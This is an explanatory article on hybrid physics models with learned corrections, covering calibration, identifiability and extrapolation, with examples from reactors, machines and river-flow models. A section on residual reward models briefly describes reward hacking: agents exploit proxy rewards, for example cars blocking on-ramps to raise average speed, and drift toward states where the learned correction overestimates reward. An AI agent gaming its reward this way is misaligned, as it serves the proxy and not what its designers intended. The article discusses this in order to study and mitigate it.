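# How physics models with learned corrections extrapolate, and what this implies for residual reward models

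## What a physics model with a learned correction is

A physics model with a learned correction combines a set of equations from physics, chemistry or engineering with a statistical model, usually a neural network. The equations describe the main behaviour of a system but leave something out, and the statistical model estimates the resulting error from data. Engineers call the combination a hybrid model. They also call it a grey-box model, because it falls between the "white box" of known equations and the "black box" of pure machine learning. Researchers have built these models for chemical reactors, racing cars and bridge cables, and more recently for the reward functions used to train robots.

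### The additive equation

In a stirred tank, a substance A breaks down with the help of a catalyst. The textbook model makes the rate of breakdown proportional to the concentration of A, so the concentration falls as $c(t) = c_0 e^{-kt}$, with a fixed rate constant $k$. Real catalysts lose activity as they age, and the textbook equation omits this loss, which depends on temperature, the composition of the mixture and time. *A review and perspective on hybrid modeling methodologies* (Schweidtmann, Zhang and von Stosch, 2024) uses this reaction to show how a learned part can fill a gap in known chemistry. As an invented example, suppose $k$ starts at 0.10 per hour and decays as $e^{-0.05t}$. After 20 hours, 28.2 per cent of A remains, whereas the textbook equation, with $k$ fixed at 0.10, predicts 13.5 per cent.

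With enough measurements from the tank, an engineer can keep the equation and add a term:

$$y = f(x;\theta) + g(x;\varphi) + \varepsilon$$

The target quantity $y$ is the measured concentration, and $x$ stands for the inputs (time, temperature and the starting charge). The function $f$ is the **baseline**, the model that exists before any learning, and $\theta$ holds its few physical parameters, such as $k$. The function $g$ is the **correction**. Its parameters $\varphi$ may be thousands of network weights and have no physical meaning. The last term, $\varepsilon$, is measurement noise. The **residual** is the true difference between the target and the baseline's prediction, which is 14.7 percentage points at hour 20. The correction is a learned estimate of the residual and can differ from it.

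The engineer usually fits $\theta$ first, freezes it, subtracts the baseline's predictions from the data and trains $g$ on what is left, sometimes readjusting $\theta$ afterwards. The order matters because a flexible $g$ can make up for almost any choice of $\theta$, so the data alone do not determine how much of the prediction should come from each. *Deep Grey-Box Modeling With Adaptive Data-Driven Models* (Takeishi and Kalousis, 2022) proves this for neural networks.

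*From Grey-Box to Green-Box* (2026) applies this method to the stay cables of a bridge. Cables expand linearly with temperature, so the baseline is a straight line fitted to the first 500 pairs of temperature and deflection. A neural network or a Gaussian process (a statistical method that interpolates between data points and estimates the uncertainty of each prediction) then learns the difference between that line and the measurements. In *Advancing hybrid modeling of Saccharomyces cerevisiae fermentation with mixed carbon sources*, the mechanistic model of a yeast fermentation predicts too little glucose early in the run, when sucrose is splitting and releasing more glucose. A recurrent network that uses the residuals brings the predictions closer to the measurements in both the training and test runs.

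### Parallel, serial and stepwise forms

The additive equation describes a **parallel hybrid**. The baseline can describe the system without help, and the learned part only improves its output. In a **serial hybrid** the learned part supplies an unknown term or parameter inside the baseline's equations. For the ageing catalyst, a network would estimate the rate constant from the current conditions, and the chemistry would turn that estimate into a concentration:

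$$\frac{dc}{dt} = -\,g(T, c, t;\varphi)\; c$$

(Some authors also call the reverse order serial, with the physics feeding its output into the learned part.)

Vehicle models have been built in both forms. *Embedding Physics Priors in Robot Learning* (Piccinini, Schulze and colleagues, 2026) describes a racing-car model of the parallel form, in which a small network trained on limited track data corrects the output of simplified vehicle equations. Other groups have replaced only the tyre formula, which requires expensive test machines to calibrate, with a network that predicts tyre forces.

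A third variant adds the correction to a rate of change:

$$\frac{dc}{dt} = -kc + g(c, T;\varphi)$$

A computer solves such an equation in small steps of length $\Delta t$, repeatedly computing $c_{n+1} = c_n + \Delta t\,[-kc_n + g(c_n, T_n;\varphi)]$. Takeishi and Kalousis call additive equations of this kind one of the most common forms in the literature on deep grey-box models. This variant behaves differently from a parallel model, though both add the correction to the physics, because the correction's output at one step changes the concentration from which both parts start at the next. Errors in the correction therefore feed back into its own inputs.

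### Why people build hybrids

The first reason is to save data. Schweidtmann and colleagues give the example of a system with three adjustable inputs that affect the output singly and in combination. A purely learned model needs experiments at two settings of each input, or $2^3 = 8$ in all. If theory supplies the effect of the third input, as a factor $x_3/(x_3+p)$, four experiments on the other two are enough. One 250-millilitre culture of mammalian cells can cost several hundred dollars, so halving the number of experiments matters. But this saving comes from removing an input from the learned part. An additive correction that still takes all three inputs saves data only if the residual is a simpler function than the full input-output relationship.

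Hybrids also retain physical laws, to a degree that depends on their form. A parallel correction can make a predicted concentration negative, for example by subtracting five percentage points from a prediction of two per cent, because the additive equation has no lower limit. In the serial reactor model, the concentration stays above zero whatever rate constant the network returns.

Another reason to use a hybrid is the hope that its physics will help it predict outside the training data. *On the Automatic Discovery of Optimal Hybrid First Principles* (2026) states the usual premise that first-principles models can predict over wide operating regimes without much data, while learned models are easier to build and adapt. Takeishi and Kalousis find it natural to expect a hybrid to extrapolate better, because a theory is supposed to hold outside the data, and they cite several experiments that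 report this. They add that a rigorous analysis is difficult when the hybrid includes a deep network. Schweidtmann and colleagues think the parallel form helps mainly within its training conditions, because its learned part has no basis for describing the system outside them. They credit serial hybrids with better extrapolation, which van Can and colleagues, among others, demonstrated in the late 1990s.

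The literature on machine maintenance gives some reason for that caution. *Physics-Informed Machine Learning in Prognostics and Health Management* (Braun, Raible and Huber, 2026) reviews methods that combine physics with learning to detect faults and predict wear. The studies it covers consistently reported that these methods predicted better than conventional ones, but the review found too little evidence that adding physics fixes the known weaknesses of pure learning, such as poor generalisation.

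### Origins and present use

The idea came out of chemical engineering. In *A hybrid neural network‐first principles approach to process modeling*, Psichogios and Ungar (1992) modelled a fed-batch bioreactor, a tank of growing cells that receives nutrients during the run. They built a serial hybrid, keeping the equations they trusted and using a neural network to estimate the process parameters that nobody could measure. They reported that the hybrid interpolated and extrapolated better than a standard network. By 1994 Thompson and Kramer had also described the parallel arrangement, in which a network represents the physical model's error.

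Statisticians arrived at the additive form while calibrating computer simulations. In 2001 Marc Kennedy and Anthony O'Hagan published a Bayesian calibration method that uses a Gaussian process to represent the discrepancy between the simulator and reality. Chemists adopted the idea under the name "delta-learning" in 2015, when Raghunathan Ramakrishnan and colleagues trained a model to predict the difference between a quantum-chemical calculation that takes little compute and one that takes much more. The terminology still varies. *Implicit and explicit treatments of model error in numerical simulation* (2025) uses the term "delta" model, control engineers say "grey-box", and roboticists say "residual learning".

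Learned corrections are an established technique in robotics, though one among many. Of the 329 references in Piccinini and colleagues' survey, 232 embed physics in robot learning, and its discussion of residual learning covers about twenty papers, on cars, robot arms, motors and a robot that throws objects. Braun and colleagues searched databases for the broader field, which includes every way of mixing physics with learning. Their searches returned 6,586 records for January 2012 to August 2024 and another 1,874 for the following eight months or so, though these counts include duplicates and irrelevant hits.

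### Training range, extrapolation and two kinds of test

The **training range** is the region of inputs that the training data cover, and **extrapolation** is prediction for inputs outside it. In the bridge cable example, the weather grew steadily colder during recording, so a model trained on the first tenth of the data had to predict deflections at temperatures below any in its training set. The linear baseline improved the hybrid's performance at those colder temperatures.

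With several inputs, a model can extrapolate even when each input is within the range of its training data. If a reactor's records include hot runs and dilute runs but no run that was both, predicting a hot, dilute run is extrapolation. The two parts of a hybrid can also have different ranges. Schweidtmann and colleagues point out that a correction with only a few inputs may stay inside its training range while the baseline extrapolates in the others.

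A test's result depends as much on how the hybrid gets its inputs as on where those inputs lie. An **offline test** scores single predictions on recorded inputs. For example, the tester gives the hybrid the measured state of the tank at noon, compares its prediction for one minute past noon with the record, and then starts again from the next measured state. In a **coupled test**, the hybrid receives one starting state and runs forward on its own outputs. An error of 0.1 points per step is small in an offline test, but over a hundred coupled steps it can add up to ten points if the errors share a sign and nothing in the system damps them. By then the hybrid may also have left its training range.

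### Three models to compare

A claim that a hybrid extrapolates well needs comparisons with both the physics alone and learning alone. The ageing catalyst shows why. Suppose the data end at hour 20 and both learned models fit them perfectly. After that, each continues in a straight line at its average slope over the last ten hours of data. (Real networks and Gaussian processes extrapolate in their own ways; the straight line is a stand-in.) The percentage of A remaining is then as follows.

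| Hour | True value | Physics alone | Learning alone | Hybrid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 46 | 37 | 46 | 46 |
| 20 | 28 | 14 | 28 | 28 |
| 40 | 18 | 2 | −6 | 28 |
| 60 | 15 | 0 | −41 | 39 |

At hour 40 the hybrid is the best of the three. At hour 60 it is still much better than learning alone but worse than the uncorrected textbook equation, because the correction kept growing after the true residual had levelled off. If the hybrid were compared only with a neural network, it would look successful at both times.

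A hybrid with a wrong mechanism built into it may also do worse than a network with no physics, because neural networks can approximate any continuous function given enough data and capacity. Schweidtmann and colleagues trace this warning to Psichogios and Ungar's original paper.

Some published comparisons test a hybrid against both the physics model alone and a purely learned model. In *Integrated hybrid modelling of lignin bioconversion*, a hybrid model of a bacterial process outperformed both the usual mechanistic models and the purely learned ones on a fed-batch reactor that required extrapolation, across various starting concentrations. The "true" reactor was a simulation, which made the test cleaner than one on a real plant. TossingBot, the throwing robot in Piccinini and colleagues' survey, was tested on real objects. A ballistic formula predicts the release velocity, and a learned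 residual adjusts it for friction, air resistance and an off-centre grip. The combination threw more accurately than either the formula or a purely learned system. *Implicit and explicit treatments of model error in numerical simulation* describes a hybrid forecaster for the Kuramoto–Sivashinsky equation, a standard chaotic test problem, that extended the forecast horizon beyond that of the physics alone. This coupled result is encouraging, but it doesn't show how a purely learned forecaster would have done.

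### The same sum with a reward in place of the physics

In reinforcement learning an agent learns by trial and error to collect as much reward as it can, and someone has to define the reward. A **proxy reward** is an easy-to-compute score that only approximates what people want. For example, average vehicle speed is a plausible proxy for good traffic flow, but cars can raise it by blocking motorway on-ramps. A **residual reward model** keeps the proxy and adds a correction learned from human judgements or other scarce true labels, $\hat r(s,a) = r_{\text{proxy}}(s,a) + g(s,a;\varphi)$, where $s$ is the situation and $a$ the agent's action. *Residual Reward Models* (Cao, Rogel-García and colleagues, 2025) takes the proxy from a hand-written formula, code generated by a language model, or demonstrations, and trains the correction on choices between pairs of short clips of behaviour. The formula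 has the same form as the reactor's, but the labels are comparisons rather than measurements of $y$, and the inputs change during training. An agent trained on the sum changes its behaviour to raise it, and so moves into situations that the labels did not cover, including any where the correction is too high. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill, 2025) therefore collects labels in rounds. It trains an agent on the current sum, collects preferences between the agent's behaviour and that of a reference policy, and refits the correction before training again.

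## Why the data do not settle what belongs to the physics and what to the correction

An engineer who fits an additive hybrid can measure only the sum of its two parts. No instrument reads off the baseline's share or the correction's share, and many pairs add up to the same total. Suppose a parameter value $\theta$ and a correction $g$ fit the data. For any other value $\theta'$,

$$f(x;\theta) + g(x) = f(x;\theta') + \big[\,g(x) + f(x;\theta) - f(x;\theta')\,\big]$$

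The bracket depends only on $x$, so it could itself serve as the correction. If the learned part is flexible enough to represent it, $\theta'$ fits exactly as well as $\theta$. The split then lacks **identifiability**, meaning that no amount of data from the same range can determine it uniquely. The argument requires this flexibility, because if $g$ could only be a constant, most values of $\theta$ would leave errors that $g$ could not remove.

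Every split between physics and correction gives the same predictions within the range of the data, but different splits can give very different predictions outside it. Let the truth be $y = 2x$, let the data cover inputs from 0 to 1, and let the baseline be $\theta x$. One engineer chooses $\theta = 2$ with no correction, and another chooses $\theta = 1.5$ with the correction $0.5x$. Their hybrids agree at every input from 0 to 1. Suppose that beyond $x = 1$ the correction keeps its last value, which is 0.5 for the second engineer. At $x = 10$ the hybrids then predict 20 and 15.5. In general the prediction there is $2 + 9\theta$, so the choice of $\theta$, which does not affect the fit, can produce any prediction at all. If the second engineer's correction had continued along $0.5x$, both hybrids would have predicted 20. The predictions therefore differ only because the split is arbitrary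 and the correction stops following its formula where the data end.

Loeppky, Bingham and Welch (2006), in *Computer Model Calibration or Tuning in Practice*, showed how much the split between physics and correction can vary. They simulated a chemical concentration that follows $1.5 + 3.5e^{-1.7x}$ at time $x$, with three noisy readings at each of 11 times between 0 and 3. Their baseline, $5e^{-tx}$, falls towards zero instead of levelling off at 1.5. They fixed the decay rate $t$ at each of 31 values from 0 to 3 and fitted a correction each time. At $t = 0$ the baseline stays at 5, so the correction has to subtract about 3.5 by time 3. At $t = 3$ the baseline is almost zero by then, so the correction has to add about 1.5. The baseline and the correction changed considerably from one fit to the next, but their sum hardly changed.

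The same thing happened with measurements from resistance spot welding, a factory process in which an electric current melts two metal sheets together. A simulator predicts the size of the weld, but one of its inputs, which affects the heat generated where the sheets touch, has no known value. Loeppky and colleagues combined 47 simulator runs with 120 measured welds and found that the data supported several quite different values of that input about equally, and that all of them led to very similar predicted weld sizes. An engineer who only wants weld sizes under similar conditions, and who keeps the correction in the prediction, doesn't need to know the input's true value.

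### Kennedy and O'Hagan's model

Kennedy and O'Hagan (2001), in *Bayesian calibration of computer models*, set out what became the standard statistical treatment of an imperfect simulator. They wrote each measurement $z_i$ as

$$z_i = \rho f(x_i;\theta) + \delta(x_i) + \varepsilon_i$$

Here $\delta$ is the residual that remains even at the true value of $\theta$, and $\varepsilon_i$ is the noise, as before. Kennedy and O'Hagan called $\delta$ the model inadequacy, and later authors usually call it the **discrepancy**. The factor $\rho$ rescales the simulator, and most later authors set it to 1. Earlier practitioners adjusted the parameters until the simulator matched the data, then predicted as if the fitted values were correct. Kennedy and O'Hagan wanted predictions that allowed for the remaining uncertainty about the parameters and corrected the simulator's errors. They illustrated the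 method with data from a release of nuclear radiation at Tomsk.

Because $\delta$ is unknown, they gave it a Gaussian process prior, which assigns a joint normal distribution to its values at any set of inputs. The analyst chooses a covariance function, which sets how strongly the values at two inputs vary together. A common choice is $\sigma^2 e^{-\phi(x-x')^2}$, where $\sigma$ is the typical size of the discrepancy and $\phi$ controls how quickly it can vary with $x$.

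The textbook chapter *Chapter 8 Calibration and Sensitivity* goes through the calculation for a simulator that runs quickly. The analyst picks a value of $\theta$, subtracts the simulator's outputs from the measurements to get a list of differences $r(\theta)$, and scores them:

$$\log L(\theta) = -\tfrac{1}{2}\log|\Sigma| - \tfrac{1}{2}\, r(\theta)^{\top}\Sigma^{-1} r(\theta) + \text{constant}$$

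The matrix $\Sigma$ combines the covariance function with the noise. A high score means that the differences look like a typical draw from the Gaussian process plus noise. Scoring many values of $\theta$, and weighting each score by how plausible the analyst considered that value beforehand, gives a probability distribution for $\theta$. To make a prediction, the analyst adds the estimated discrepancy to the simulator's output and averages over that distribution. When the simulator is slow, a second Gaussian process approximates it, which adds another component whose errors the others can mask.

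Every value of $\theta$ has some discrepancy that would fit perfectly, but the method still ranks the values through the covariance function. A value scores well if the discrepancy it requires is small and smooth, which is an assumption about how the physics fails. Kennedy and O'Hagan warned in their original paper that it is dangerous to read the fitted values as the true physical ones, as Sung and Tuo recall in *A review on computer model calibration*.

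Fitting can correctly attribute everything to the physics in one situation, when a fast simulator would match reality exactly at the right parameter value. For a case of this kind, Loeppky and colleagues proved that with enough data the maximum-likelihood estimate of the discrepancy's variance goes to zero, which in effect switches the correction off. Even when the correction is off, the parameter may be wrong, because the total discrepancy is the simulator's own error at the true parameter value plus the error from using a different value, and the two can cancel. In any case, people build hybrids because no parameter value makes the baseline right.

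### The simple machine

Brynjarsdóttir and O'Hagan studied the consequences in 2014 with an example small enough to check by hand. O'Hagan (2016), in *UQ and Inverting Imperfect Models*, gives its details. A machine turns effort $x$ into work. The baseline is $\beta x$, where $\beta$ is the machine's ideal efficiency, and the true value of $\beta$ is 0.65. Friction and other losses make the real output

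$$\zeta(x) = \frac{0.65\,x}{1 + 0.05\,x}$$

The two agree closely at low effort and separate as $x$ grows. The efficiency still has a clear physical meaning despite the losses, because it is the slope of the true curve at $x = 0$.

O'Hagan first fitted $\beta x$ with no discrepancy term, using data spread evenly over three ranges. The table gives the estimates of $\beta$, with their uncertainty in brackets.

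| Number of measurements | $x$ from 0.1 to 2 | $x$ from 0.1 to 4 | $x$ from 2 to 6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 11 | 0.549 (0.063) | 0.562 (0.029) | 0.533 (0.023) |
| 31 | 0.656 (0.038) | 0.570 (0.017) | 0.529 (0.011) |
| 91 | 0.611 (0.021) | 0.571 (0.012) | 0.528 (0.007) |
| Unlimited | 0.605 (0) | 0.565 (0) | 0.529 (0) |

One entry, 0.656, is close to the truth by luck, and more data on the same range move the estimate away from it. With unlimited data the uncertainty vanishes, but every estimate is still wrong. Each range also gives a different wrong estimate, because the best straight line through a curve depends on which part of the curve it is fitted to. The estimate of 0.565 from the middle range predicts 0.85 at $x = 1.5$, where the true output is 0.91, and 3.39 at $x = 6$, where the true output is 3.00.

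Adding a vague discrepancy term, a Gaussian process with mean zero, makes the prediction good at $x = 1.5$, which is within the range of the data, and more measurements improve it further. The distribution for $\beta$ becomes much broader and no longer tightens around a wrong value, but it still misses the true value of 0.65. All the data lie below $x = 4$, and extra measurements do not improve the prediction at $x = 6$. O'Hagan judges that prediction still acceptable but warns that predictions get worse further out, where the intervals are wide but may still be too narrow.

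The informed version builds knowledge of friction into the Gaussian process by requiring the discrepancy and its slope to be zero at $x = 0$, and the slope to be negative at $x = 0.5$ and $x = 1.5$. This means the machine loses nothing at very low effort and loses more as effort rises. Woody, Ghaffari and Hund (2019), in *Bayesian Model Calibration for Extrapolative Prediction via Gibbs Posteriors*, report that this kind of knowledge improved the estimates, and they read the 2014 study as showing that only advance knowledge of the discrepancy's form reduces the bias. O'Hagan draws a similar conclusion for predictions outside the data, but adds that the analyst must also know how the discrepancy behaves there, which he calls "seriously challenging". All four constraints apply at $x = 1.5$ or below, far from $x = 6$.

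The right value of $\beta$ would not be enough for the hybrid to extrapolate correctly. At $x = 6$, where the true value is 3.00, the true efficiency of 0.65 gives 3.90 before correction, while the wrong efficiency of 0.565 gives 3.39. With the true efficiency, the correction must therefore reach −0.90, but the largest in magnitude it could have learned from the data is −0.43, at $x = 4$. If the correction stays at that value beyond $x = 4$, the hybrid predicts 3.47. With the 0.565 baseline, the residual at $x = 4$ is only −0.09, and holding it constant gives 3.30. The physically correct split extrapolates worse here because it needs a larger correction where there are no data to learn it from.

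O'Hagan's other example shows how a wrong parameter can cause large errors far from the data. An object in a hot medium warms up and then cools as the medium cools. The baseline for its temperature is $\theta_1 t e^{-\theta_2 t}$, and the truth is $10t(1 + t^2/10)^{-1.5}$, which peaks at 12.2 at time 2.24. With 91 readings taken before time 1 and no discrepancy term, the fitted baseline put the peak at 19.4 at time 5.0. Fitting to readings between times 0.4 and 4, which include the peak, put it at 11.9 at time 2.5. But this good match to the data did not show that the physics was right, since the same fit gave the worst estimate of the initial heating rate, 12.8 against a true value of 10. The early readings had given 10.6.

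*The ball-drop model*, a teaching example based on a notebook by Sunil Jaiswal, also shows the benefit of knowing how the baseline fails. A simulated 1-kilogram ball falls from a 60-metre tower against a drag force of $0.4v^2$. After one second it moves at about 4.8 metres per second, roughly half the speed it would have without drag. The task is to recover the acceleration due to gravity and the starting speed using a baseline that leaves out drag. Without a discrepancy term, the estimates were wrong, and their uncertainty ranges narrowed as velocity and acceleration readings were added to the height readings. With a conservative Gaussian process as the discrepancy term, the estimated ranges covered the true values. A more informed Gaussian process used the physics of drag, rather than any measurement of this ball, to encode that a drag-free model is most reliable early in the fall, while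 the ball is slow. It gave tighter estimates, and with all three kinds of reading it nearly recovered the true values.

### Why prediction can succeed where calibration fails

The examples leave open whether a vague Gaussian process would find the right parameter if the data were good enough. Tuo and Wu (2015), in *A theoretical framework for calibration in computer models*, worked out what the estimate converges to. They simplified Kennedy and O'Hagan's method by assuming a fast simulator, noise-free measurements, a known covariance function and a maximum-likelihood fit. Write $\epsilon(x,\theta) = \zeta(x) - f(x;\theta)$ for the residual that a given $\theta$ leaves. As the data points fill the experimental region, the estimate of $\theta$ approaches the value that minimises

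$$\|\epsilon(\cdot,\theta)\|_{\mathcal N}$$

This norm depends on the analyst's covariance function and heavily penalises rapid variation. A different covariance function would generally lead to a different limit, so the analyst's assumption about the discrepancy still affects the answer even with unlimited data.

Tuo and Wu compare this limit with the value $\theta^*$ that minimises the ordinary squared error, $\int \epsilon(x,\theta)^2\,dx$. The two generally differ, and in this sense they call the calibration inconsistent. To show that the gap can be large, they imagined three simulators of the same process on inputs from −1 to 1. The first has a large, smooth error, and the third has a small error that oscillates as $\sin 2\pi x$. The third is closer to the truth than the first at every input. But with 11 data points, the quantity that the fit minimises was 12.6 for the first simulator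 and 17,979 for the third, so the method selected the first. It also selected the first when they estimated $\phi$ from the data, within the limits they tried.

A milder case in Sung and Tuo's review uses 31 noisy measurements and a simulator that cannot match the truth at any parameter value. The best-fitting value was −0.179. Kennedy and O'Hagan's method estimated −0.082, and a method that directly targets the best fit estimated −0.184. At −0.082, the simulator's own curve differed visibly from the true one, though the discrepancy term could correct for this.

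A "consistent" method here is one that reliably finds $\theta^*$, the parameter with the smallest average error over the region, which need not be the physical value. For the simple machine with data from 0.1 to 4, $\theta^*$ is the 0.565 in the table, while the true efficiency is 0.65. Remedies such as orthogonal Gaussian processes restrict the correction so that it cannot imitate a change in $\theta$. This gives the split between physics and correction a definite meaning but does not by itself make it the true split.

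Prediction is a different matter. Tuo and Wu (2017), in *Prediction based on the Kennedy-O'Hagan calibration model*, proved that the method's predictions approach the truth throughout the experimental region even though its parameter estimates may not. For noise-free data and a common family of covariance functions, the prediction $\hat y_\theta(x)$ made with any permitted $\theta$ satisfies

$$|\hat y_\theta(x) - \zeta(x)| \;\le\; C\,h^{\nu}\,\sup_{\theta}\|\epsilon(\cdot,\theta)\|$$

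Here $h$ is the largest distance from any point in the region to its nearest measurement, $\nu$ describes the smoothness of the Gaussian process, and $C$ does not depend on $\theta$. The norm on the right is again one that increases with roughness as well as size. As measurements fill the region, $h$ shrinks to zero, and so does the error, for all values of $\theta$ at once.

Both theorems can hold because the prediction uses only the sum of the baseline and the correction. For any fixed $\theta$, however bad, each measurement gives the residual at one input, and with enough measurements the Gaussian process can interpolate that residual as closely as one likes. Adding the baseline back then cancels the error from $\theta$. Estimating $\theta$ itself would require choosing between residuals that all fit perfectly, and only the analyst's covariance function provides a basis for that choice.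 Tuo and Wu extended the prediction result to noisy measurements. They also argue that calibration can lower the bound on the prediction error by a constant factor, because a suitable $\theta$ leaves a residual that is easier to learn, but that it does not make the error shrink faster as data accumulate.

The guarantee holds only within the experimental region. If all the measurements of the simple machine lie below 4, the point $x = 6$ is at least 2 units from the nearest one, whether there are 11 or a million. Woody and colleagues therefore treat calibration for use within the range of the data and for use beyond it as separate problems. For use beyond that range, they estimate the physical parameters without fitting a discrepancy function, because they argue that such a function improves only interpolation. They still need an assumption about the form of the discrepancy to estimate how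 uncertain those parameters are.

### Baselines with no free parameters

Some baselines have no parameters to calibrate. A fast quantum-chemical calculation with fixed settings gives one energy for a given molecule, and a hand-written proxy reward usually gives one score for a given action. The residual is then a single function, $r(x) = \zeta(x) - f(x)$. Each direct measurement of the target gives the residual's value at one input, apart from noise, so nobody has to decide how to divide the fit between the baseline and the correction. Tuo and Wu show that the residual for each fixed $\theta$ can be learned wherever the measurements are dense, which covers this case too.

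Freezing $\theta$ before training the correction, as engineers often do, also fixes the residual, but the residual still depends on the value chosen for $\theta$. If an engineer freezes the simple machine's efficiency at 0.65, the residual at $x = 4$ is −0.43. At 0.565, it is −0.09. Each figure is correct for its own baseline. Likewise, in the bridge-cable model, a line fitted to other readings would have left the correction a different residual to learn.

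Fixing the baseline does not determine the residual outside the data. Suppose two machines both follow the true law up to $x = 4$. One continues to follow it, while the other reaches its limit there and its output stays at 2.17 at higher inputs. With the baseline fixed at $0.65x$, the residual at $x = 6$ is −0.90 for the first machine and −1.73 for the second. An engineer with perfect measurements at every input below 4 would know the residual exactly over that range but could not tell which machine they had.

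## River-flow models in which the network overrides the physics

Hydrologists have checked on hundreds of real rivers how much of a hybrid's physics survives training. Their task is to predict a river's daily flow from rainfall, temperature and evaporation. Traditional models treat the land that drains into the river, called its basin, as one or more connected tanks of water. With a single tank the equations are

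$$\frac{dS}{dt} = P - E - Q, \qquad Q = \frac{S}{k}$$

Here $S$ is the stored water, $P$ the rainfall, $E$ the evaporation and $Q$ the flow into the river, all measured as depths of water spread over the basin. The constant $k$, in days, sets how slowly the tank drains. The first equation is conservation of water, and the second is a simplification that is not exact for any real hillside.

In these serial hybrids, a long short-term memory network (LSTM), a neural network that carries information forward from one time step to the next, takes in the weather and a description of the basin and sets new parameters for the storage model each day. The storage equations then compute the flow, and training adjusts the network until that flow matches the measurements.

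Even with a single tank, the network has a lot of freedom. Suppose the tank holds 50 millimetres of water and the river carries 5 millimetres that day. Setting $k$ to 10 days gives the right flow. If the tank holds 47 millimetres the next day and the river rises to 20, the right $k$ is 2.35. In general, $k_t = S_t/Q_t$ reproduces any flow, provided the tank holds enough water and $k$ is allowed to take that value. The network has to predict $Q_t$ to do this, but LSTMs can predict river flow without any physics. As with an additive correction, an accurate prediction is therefore little evidence about the baseline.

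These hybrids differ from additive corrections in two other ways. The network can release only water that the equations have stored, whereas an additive correction can supply any amount, including water from rain that the gauges missed. The network can also change how the tanks behave, but an additive correction leaves the baseline's output intact, so an engineer can always check how much of that output the correction cancels.

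### Three storage models, one of them nonsense

Acuña Espinoza, Loritz and colleagues (2024), in *To bucket or not to bucket*, attached an LSTM to three storage models of basins in Great Britain. The Simple Hydrological Model (SHM) is a conventional design with eight parameters and five stores: snow, soil, and three that feed the river at fast, medium and slow rates. The Bucket model has one tank and two parameters. The third model, Nonsense, is deliberately wrong. Rain enters the slow groundwater store first, moves through the medium store into the soil, and reaches the river from there.

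They trained the networks on the years 1980 to 1997 and tested them on 1998 to 2008. The score was the Nash–Sutcliffe efficiency,

$$\text{NSE} = 1 - \frac{\sum (Q_{\text{obs}} - Q_{\text{sim}})^2}{\sum (Q_{\text{obs}} - \bar Q_{\text{obs}})^2}$$

which is 1 for a perfect prediction and 0 for a model no better than the river's average flow. Álvarez Chaves, Acuña Espinoza and colleagues (2026), in *When physics gets in the way*, later retrained all the models on 671 basins, and no median moved by more than 0.013. The table gives the retrained scores, together with a soil-moisture comparison from the 2024 study.

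| Storage model | Median NSE, physics alone | Median NSE, hybrid | Hybrid's median correlation with soil moisture |
|---|---|---|---|
| SHM | 0.747 | 0.839 | 0.86 |
| Bucket | 0.582 | 0.852 | 0.82 |
| Nonsense | 0.511 | 0.801 | 0.85 |

The plain LSTM scored 0.865, higher than any hybrid. Acuña Espinoza and colleagues had expected the Bucket hybrid's single tank to limit the network, but that hybrid came closest to the LSTM. The Nonsense hybrid, in which water runs backwards, predicted better than the conventional SHM without a network, though its structure still lowered its score by about 0.06 relative to the LSTM. In the 2024 experiment, training had pushed the drainage parameters of the Nonsense hybrid's first two stores to their permitted limits, so wider limits might have raised its score.

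Unlike a plain LSTM, a hybrid directly gives values for quantities it was not trained on. The water level in its soil store, for example, ought to follow soil moisture. The 2024 study compared this level with ERA5-Land, a reconstruction of past land conditions, and found a median correlation of 0.86 for the SHM hybrid. The other entries in the table's last column weaken this as evidence for the physics. Rain and evaporation largely determine soil moisture and are also inputs to all of these models, so even a wrongly placed store fills and empties at about the right times. Neither a good fit to the flow nor a good correlation with an untrained variable can therefore show that the baseline is right, or that the hybrid is using it as intended. Other researchers had already recovered soil moisture from a plain LSTM, with a median correlation of 0.9, by training a small extra model to read its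 internal values.

The soil store in the SHM hybrid also had a median correlation of 0.96 with the soil store in SHM alone. Acuña Espinoza and colleagues took this as a sign that the network was operating that store consistently, and concluded that the physics had kept part of its meaning. The comparison covers only one of the model's five stores.

Some of the hybrids' disadvantage comes from enforcing conservation of mass, even though that law is certainly true. In the 2024 tests, the LSTM scored below zero in 3 basins and the SHM hybrid in 44, and 37 of those 44 were also among the worst basins for SHM alone. The researchers suspected the input data. If the gauges record too little rain, a model that conserves water cannot produce enough flow, while an LSTM can learn to compensate. *On strictly enforced mass conservation constraints for modeling the rainfall-runoff process* supports this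 explanation, finding that enforcing the water balance appears to reduce a model's overall skill. An additive correction could add the missing water.

### How training neutralises a constraint

Álvarez Chaves and colleagues examined the Nonsense hybrid at one basin (73014), where it predicted about as well as the other hybrids. They plotted each store's contents and each parameter over time and found that training had disabled most of the hybrid's structure.

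The water level in the groundwater store had become almost constant because the network set the drainage parameter so that water effectively bypassed the store. The soil store has a maximum capacity, and any water above it runs off at once. The network made this capacity rise and fall with the contents, so the store was always just full and new water passed straight through. The capacity averaged 83.5 millimetres in the hybrid, compared with 398.6 when it was calibrated as a fixed value. The remaining model worked like a single tank with a delay, close to the Bucket model.

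In the same basin, the network also overrode SHM, a respectable model. The hybrid left SHM's slow store unused and sent most of the water through the fast one. SHM alone already predicted this river well, and the hybrid's predicted flow looked much the same, so comparing the two flow curves would not have revealed the change. In *Physics-constrained or physics-ignored*, Guthke, Álvarez Chaves and colleagues (2026) describe such overwriting as silent and call it risky to claim that a hybrid is interpretable on the basis of the constraints its designers wrote down.

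### Measuring the network's activity with entropy

Inspecting stores by eye is slow, so Álvarez Chaves and colleagues proposed a number for how hard the network works against the physics. If the physics were perfect, constant parameters would suffice and the network would have nothing to do. The more the physics is wrong, the more the network has to vary. They measure the variation as differential entropy,

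$$H(X) = -\int p(x)\,\log p(x)\,dx$$

where $p$ is the distribution of values that $X$ takes over the test period. A quantity spread evenly over an interval of width 1 has an entropy of 0. Over a width of 0.1 the entropy is −2.3, and it falls towards minus infinity as the quantity approaches a constant. More negative therefore means less activity.

Comparing the entropy of the parameters is misleading when models have different numbers of them, because adding one nearly constant parameter lowers the joint entropy. The researchers therefore measured the entropy of the LSTM's hidden states, the internal values from which it computes its outputs. Every network in a comparison has the same number of these, and all lie between −1 and 1. The reference point is a plain LSTM trained on the same task. The researchers interpret lower entropy in a hybrid as a sign that its physics made the prediction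 task easier, and higher entropy as a sign that the network had to work around the physics.

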